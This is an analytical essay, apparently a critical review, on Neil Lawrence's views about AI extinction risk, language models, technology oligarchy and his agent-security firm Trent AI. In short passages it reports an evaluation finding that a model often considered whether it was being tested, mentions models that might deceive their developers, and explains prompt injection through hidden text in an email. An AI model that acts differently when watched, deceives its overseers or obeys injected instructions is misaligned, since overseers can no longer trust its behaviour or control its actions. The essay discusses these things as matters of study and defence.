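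He had in mind the failure of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. He compared such systems to British elms, which spread by making near-identical copies of themselves, so a disease that can kill one tree can kill almost all of them. This is a good answer to Hinton's point about identical copies, because the copies share weaknesses as well as learning. But shared weaknesses are another reason to worry about advanced AI, since a dangerous flaw in a popular model would be present everywhere at once. And CrowdStrike's mistake, though expensive, didn't stop society from functioning or companies from developing more powerful AI.

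Separating power from automation is useful, but people who fear existential risk haven't necessarily confused the two. They may be worried about the combination. Many also fear that a very capable system might pursue aims that nobody intended to give it, a possibility Lawrence's answer leaves out.

Nielsen's argument in *ASI existential risk* (2025) starts closer to Lawrence's own concerns. He argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue machine implausible. Lawrence's answer is open to this criticism. He wants to spread the ability to build with AI far beyond a few large companies, which would reduce the concentration of power. If Nielsen is right about the barriers, spreading that ability could also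 put dangerous technologies within reach of more people.

### The steam engine and the boiler

Lawrence prefers to compare the threat from AI with slow ecological damage. When James Watt was building his steam engine, he worried that the boiler might blow up and kill people. He could not have known the effects of putting so much buried carbon back into the atmosphere. (Lawrence told Koetsier that Watt's friend Joseph Priestley had only recently discovered carbon dioxide, but historians usually credit Joseph Black, another friend of Watt's.) Lawrence fears that machines could do similar unseen damage to human culture.

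The comparison makes the serious point that engineers may be guarding against one danger while causing a worse one. But Watt was right to worry about boilers exploding. Explosions killed many people before better designs and regular inspections made boilers safer. That work didn't reduce carbon emissions, but an early understanding of the climate wouldn't have prevented explosions either. Lawrence's example is therefore a reason to study slow harms as well as sudden ones, but it doesn't show, as he claimed, that "existential techno risk" is the wrong way to think about AI.

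### The debate in 2026

Lawrence gave these answers before the risk of human extinction from AI became a major news story. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views after he accused leading AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. A few weeks later, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

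These numbers are personal judgements that nobody can check. But Lawrence's complaint that AGI enthusiasts lack practical experience is harder to make about Hubinger, who works for a company whose models are used all over the world.

Other academics hold views closer to Lawrence's. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the threat of destruction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that the public, which funds and fuels this technology, should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of its existential risks. Ball's complaint has the same weakness as the argument about eugenics, because a company could gain from frightening people and still be right about the danger.

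Lawrence has written little about this newer debate. His July 2026 slides for Bedford Skeptics return to bandwidth and shared culture and don't cover extinction. In an interview released on 29 September, after the row over Coxon's resignation, the Health Foundation asked him how worried people should be about AI, but the written description doesn't include his answer.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he changed his approach to the question. He writes that climate change used to be his "anxiety of choice", which is similar to Lawrence's preference for ecological comparisons. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, announced that he was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety, partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone. Gowers agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute,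 although he was less concerned than Tsimerman and wasn't sure how worried he ought to be.

Gowers also calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million, or one-thousandth of the world's population. On this reasoning, even the "slim" possibility that Phelan found in Lawrence's book would deserve a lot of attention. Lawrence could object that the 0.1% is a guess, and that similar calculations would justify spending money on almost any imaginary catastrophe. The objection would be persuasive only if he said roughly how unlikely he thinks the catastrophe is, but Koetsier, Phelan and Toms did not ask him for a number.

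## Questions about language models and who controls them

Koetsier first described how he used ChatGPT. On a visit to Toronto he had noticed concrete falling from the overpasses, so he sent ChatGPT a photograph and asked why this happens. He called ChatGPT a "curiosity machine" and said he used Google far less than before. He then asked Lawrence whether LLMs were the next wave or a dead end.

Lawrence admired language models but didn't think they would lead to AGI, however much planning ability or data developers added. He was interested in them as an interface that lets people tell a computer what they want without clicking through menus. He thought society would change beyond recognition even if nobody ever built another model.

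### The human-analogue machine

Lawrence calls an LLM a "human-analogue machine" after the analogue computer, an older kind of computer that uses one physical quantity to stand for another. A digital computer instead represents everything as numbers and follows a list of instructions. Lawrence's example on Hg's podcast was the MONIAC, which modelled an economy with flowing water. Bill Phillips, an economist from New Zealand, built the first one in London in 1949. Water pumped to the top of the machine stood for national income. As it ran down, some drained away as taxes, savings and imports, while government spending, investment and exports fed water back in. A user could raise taxes by opening a valve, then watch the tanks settle at new levels.

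LLMs run on digital computers, so the name "human-analogue machine" isn't literal. In his slides for a March 2024 lecture at St Andrews, Lawrence defines it as a machine with a "feature space" analogous to the one the brain uses to reason. A feature space is a kind of map on which related ideas lie close together. He gave Toms the example of obscenity, which the American judge Potter Stewart said he couldn't define but could recognize when he saw it. Lawrence thinks LLMs can reconstruct concepts like this.

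Predicting text could produce such a map because grammar alone doesn't settle what comes next. Suppose a woman in a story wears white to a funeral, and the next sentence begins "Her aunts were". "Shocked" is a good guess if the family lives in Yorkshire, but a poor one in parts of Asia where white is a traditional colour of mourning. During training, software adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word more likely. Over a vast amount of writing, a model whose internal states represent customs will make fewer mistakes.

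Lawrence told Koetsier that earlier researchers had tried to define ideas such as beauty from first principles, similar to how Bertrand Russell tried to build mathematics out of logic. He thinks they failed because people share these ideas, but the ideas aren't true in the way mathematics is.

There is some direct evidence for the states he describes. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside Claude that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When they strengthened the pattern, Claude began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But nobody assigns meanings to the states of an LLM the way Phillips did to the tanks in the MONIAC, so researchers have to discover those meanings afterwards. A state that seems to match a human idea may also stop matching it in an unfamiliar situation. Lawrence made a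 related point when he told unSILOed Podcast that a machine that copies people's mental shortcuts will also copy the ways they fail.

### Writing and printing at once

Lawrence told Koetsier that LLMs were like the invention of writing and the printing press at the same time. Writing allowed people to record ideas outside their heads, but for thousands of years few people could write. Printing then made texts cheap enough for many more people to own and learn from. In computing, programming languages were the equivalent of writing, because they let engineers express ideas in a form that a machine could act on. Everybody else had to use what the engineers made, such as an Excel spreadsheet. LLMs accept ordinary language, and the public got access to them almost at once.

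The weak part of the comparison is Lawrence's claim that people can now reach the computer without a big technology company in between. Most people use LLMs through a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which can raise the price, change how the model behaves or withdraw it. A printer could refuse to publish a book but couldn't alter the copies already on people's shelves. Models that anyone can download come closer to what Lawrence wants, because a hospital, for example, can keep its own copy. But the hospital still depends on a well-funded developer to train the next model.

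### Interfaces that do the work

Calling LLMs an interface was reasonable in 2024, when people mostly asked them questions. But an interface passes on requests, and by late 2026 LLMs also carry them out. AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and take a series of steps, often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A day's programming involves hundreds of small decisions, and the person who asked for the work may never see most of them.

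The MONIAC used water to model an economy without any real purchases taking place, whereas a model of how people write software produces software that runs. For work that consists of producing text or code, a good enough imitation gets the work done.

Lawrence has since written about agents in *Agents, Checklists, and the New Architecture of Intelligence* (2025), a post for Trent AI, a security company he co-founded. The post describes systems that "plan, remember, and act on our behalf". He compares agents to followers of a self-help book because they diligently carry out written plans without understanding the words as people do. He still thinks the model's intelligence matters less than what surrounds it, such as which systems an agent can reach and who is responsible when it goes wrong.

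### Modern scribes

Lawrence's political argument begins with the scribes of ancient Mesopotamia, who had power because they could read and write when most people couldn't. He told Koetsier that their successors became lawyers, accountants and civil administrators, and that society gave them duties and professional institutions to hold their power in check. He thinks software engineers are the modern scribes and the big technology companies are their guilds, but without the responsibilities. This is broadly right. Computing societies publish codes of ethics, but nobody has to join one to write software, whereas a doctor who is struck off the medical register can't practise.

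He then suggested, as what he called a provocation, that if technology companies want AI to replace people, they could start with software engineers. The next remark in the transcript is that this "isn't that close", because engineers do so much besides coding. That remark may be Koetsier's, as the transcript runs the two men's words together. Lawrence himself argued that accountants, doctors, lawyers and teachers could say the same about their jobs.

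That remark is now partly out of date, because AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. But in October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. So AI has taken over much less of the engineer's whole job than of the coding. Employers may still need fewer engineers, and Lawrence writes in a post for Trent AI that a small team can now build what once took dozens of people.

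### A world without jobs

Lawrence dismisses a jobless future both because people are interested in one another and because, as he told Toms, human attention will stay limited. He called that attention the gold of the new economy.

But limited attention also limits how many people can earn a living from it. Someone who watches a favourite comedian for an hour can't watch another in the same hour, and a few performers can reach almost everyone online. Lawrence's argument suggests that some human work will survive, but not how much or how well it will pay.

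Employment figures so far don't show a world without work. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered in Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*, found that American white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. There were 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The report named AI only as a possible cause.

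The same report is stronger evidence against Lawrence's optimism about young people. It attributed the gap to employers not hiring, rather than to layoffs, and a hiring freeze is hardest on those who don't yet have a job. Lawrence told Toms that today's 11- and 12-year-olds would be inventing new kinds of business by about 2035. He may be right, but people leaving university now need work sooner.

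### Nurses, teachers and the public

Lawrence hopes LLMs will help workers such as nurses. He told Phelan that a nurse, like his wife, might spend 30% of her time on data entry. That is more than eleven hours in a 37.5-hour week. Designers could quickly make tools to help her, but he wants her to be able to build them herself. He imagines that in 10 or 20 years everyone in a business will be able to control a computer as precisely as the best software engineer can today.

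Lawrence gave Koetsier, a Canadian, the example of a hypothetical teacher whose idea would only help French-speaking children in Quebec. A global company has little reason to build something for such a small group, and Lawrence doesn't want the teacher to have to wait until Google is interested in Quebec. This is one of his most persuasive arguments, because LLMs greatly reduce the cost of writing software for a few hundred people.

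Software that is easy to make still needs checking. In his St Andrews slides, Lawrence uses the term "intellectual debt" for the inability to explain how a software system works, and he lists the Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted branch managers on the evidence of faulty accounting software. A nurse whose home-made tool occasionally copies a dose into the wrong record may be unable to find the fault. She is accountable to her profession but hasn't trained as an engineer. Lawrence suggests that people may more easily understand a machine that represents the world in human terms, although he concedes in his slides that LLMs could also make the problem harder.

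Lawrence also cites what members of the public say they want. He told Toms about a public dialogue held in Cambridge the previous Friday, the latest of three in a short period. His team ran it with Hopkins Van Mil, a company that specialises in them, and participants discussed how AI might improve local government services. He said the public's opinions were more mature than his own or those of politicians and technology executives. Across the dialogues, people consistently asked for improvements in health care, education, social care and security.

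These are sensible priorities, and Lawrence has a point that technology companies have neglected them. He told Phelan that people had been hoping for a decade for benefits in health and education and that "we have delivered virtually nothing". ai@cam's summary of his 2024 Financial Times article quotes him as saying people are "rightly angry" about this.

The dialogues are weaker evidence about what people fear. Hg's summary says that participants ask for better services, "not killer robots", but people would be expected to ask for better services at a meeting about council services. They can want shorter hospital waiting lists and also worry about losing control of AI.

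### Why companies talk about AGI

Lawrence thinks a few large companies are keeping people from these benefits. He called them a "digital oligarchy" in his BBC interview, and he told Phelan that they guard the ability to innovate in software while everyone else has to accept what they choose to release. He complained on unSILOed Podcast that very few companies are deciding which judgements to automate, without inviting society to take part.

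Lawrence told Koetsier that such companies have a financial reason to promote AGI. Their share prices depend on the profits investors expect them to make, and he thinks investors are assuming that AI will make all the decisions and that these companies will own it. Employees are therefore surrounded by a story about AGI, whether or not they believe it. He stressed that the companies needn't be scheming, because their incentives push them to promote AGI anyway.

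Lawrence was harsher by the time he spoke to Toms, calling technology executives "eminently unqualified" to talk about the future and saying they were protecting businesses vulnerable to disruption. He thought a small firm that hears superintelligence will soon make its work meaningless might stop trying to solve its current problems.

Incentives explain promises about AGI better than they explain warnings about it. A company can raise money by saying that its product will transform the economy. It's harder to see how Anthropic profits when Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, says the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence.

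### Who should make AI safe?

When Koetsier asked how people could protect themselves from AI, Lawrence first said the current conversation was going in "utterly the wrong direction". He argued that having a central group of thinkers worry about what might go wrong and then intervene "never works", though he allowed that some central work might be necessary. He said developers should spend time with the medical staff, teachers and security experts who will use the systems, and learn what their jobs involve.

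His example was a neural network for detecting criminals. If its designers never leave their office, the system will reach police stations where nobody knows its limitations, and officers may simply follow its output. Laboratory tests could miss this problem, because even an accurate system becomes dangerous when people trust it too much.

Lawrence also blamed the economics of software, which favour selling one product to the whole world. He cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 and said that "a third of the world" had collapsed. This was an exaggeration, as Microsoft estimated that the faulty update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all those running Windows. But they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks, which supports his point that a fault in a single shared component can do damage out of proportion to the number of machines affected. He compared the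 failure with the container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, when supply chains built for efficiency had little slack to absorb the delay.

For this reason, the law he considered most important was the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, rather than a law about AI safety. The act lets the competition regulator give a powerful technology firm "strategic market status" and then set rules for its conduct. When Koetsier asked whether breaking up the largest companies would make people safer, Lawrence replied that fair access mattered more than the method, and that regulators shouldn't punish firms for being innovative. The regulator gave Google this status in general search in October 2025. Its decision covered the AI summaries in search results but not Gemini, Google's AI assistant.

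Competition policy deals with concentrated power, but it does little about a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. If ten companies share the market, a fault in one company's model will reach fewer people. But each of the ten could still release a faulty model, and a company racing nine rivals may be tempted to test less. Having a variety of models is also little protection if one of them is capable enough to cause a catastrophe alone.

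Such faults are a strong reason for central testing. A nurse can judge whether a tool suits her ward, but she can't find out whether the model behind it would deceive its developers or help someone attack a power station. Specialists can check for both before release, and one good test protects everyone who later uses the model. Lawrence's own example supports this, because CrowdStrike responded to its failure by promising more testing and gradual releases.

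Britain already has a body for this work, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes testing harder, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Maike Osborne and Fazl Barez (2026) call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Their argument implies that central testing needs more investment, whereas Lawrence wanted the effort to go elsewhere.

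ai@cam, the Cambridge programme that Lawrence leads, has since put more weight on institutions. Its *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that much of the innovation people hope for cannot happen without trustworthy bodies to regulate and evaluate AI. Lawrence said in Next Frontier AI's *Neil Lawrence, DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning, University of Cambridge* (2026) that the law will inevitably lag behind the technology, which leaves developers with a "tremendous responsibility". He recommended humility, which is hard for anyone outside a company to check.

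### Trent AI

Lawrence now has a financial interest in how companies use AI. He is co-founder and chief scientist of Trent AI, which launched in 2025 and sells security for AI agents. Tech.eu's *OpenAI and Spotify leaders back London-based AI agent security startup* (2026) names the other founders as Eno Thereska, the chief executive, and Zhenwen Dai, the chief technology officer. The company's announcement, published as Cambridge Innovation Capital's *AI-native security agents continuously scan, judge, mitigate and evaluate risk* (2026), reports $13 million in early funding. The backers include leaders at OpenAI and AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, so people from the industry he criticises have invested in his company. Trent AI's profile on a website for programmers lists a Cambridge base and 15 employees.

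The product uses AI agents to monitor other AI agents and to find and fix weaknesses. Lawrence had explained the underlying problem to Toms. Secure software keeps its instructions separate from the data it handles so that a malicious file can't take control, but machine learning breaks this rule because data shapes what the program does. The problem is easy to see in LLMs, where an agent reads both its instructions and a customer's email as text, so a sentence hidden in the email may work as an instruction.

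His solution relies partly on time limits for agents. *Agentic Security at Trent* (Lawrence, 2026), a talk to the company's staff, proposes setting one for each part of a task. When the time runs out, the agent must either finish with evidence or report "I don't know" and pass the decision to a person. The company would set each limit by weighing the disruption of interrupting someone against wasted computing and the risk of harm. This is a practical way to keep people involved, and it should catch an agent that is stuck. It is less useful against one that is confidently wrong or conceals what it is doing.

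Trent AI stands to gain if businesses adopt many agents and decide that security matters more than cleverer models, and Lawrence tells them roughly that. He held similar views before the company existed and lists his role in his public biography, so there's little reason to think he adopted the views for money. But Toms's introduction mentioned Cambridge, Amazon and the book and left out Trent AI, although the company had published Lawrence's post on agents a month earlier. Listeners who heard him say that technology executives talk up AGI because it is "in their business interests" could reasonably have wanted to know about his own business interests.
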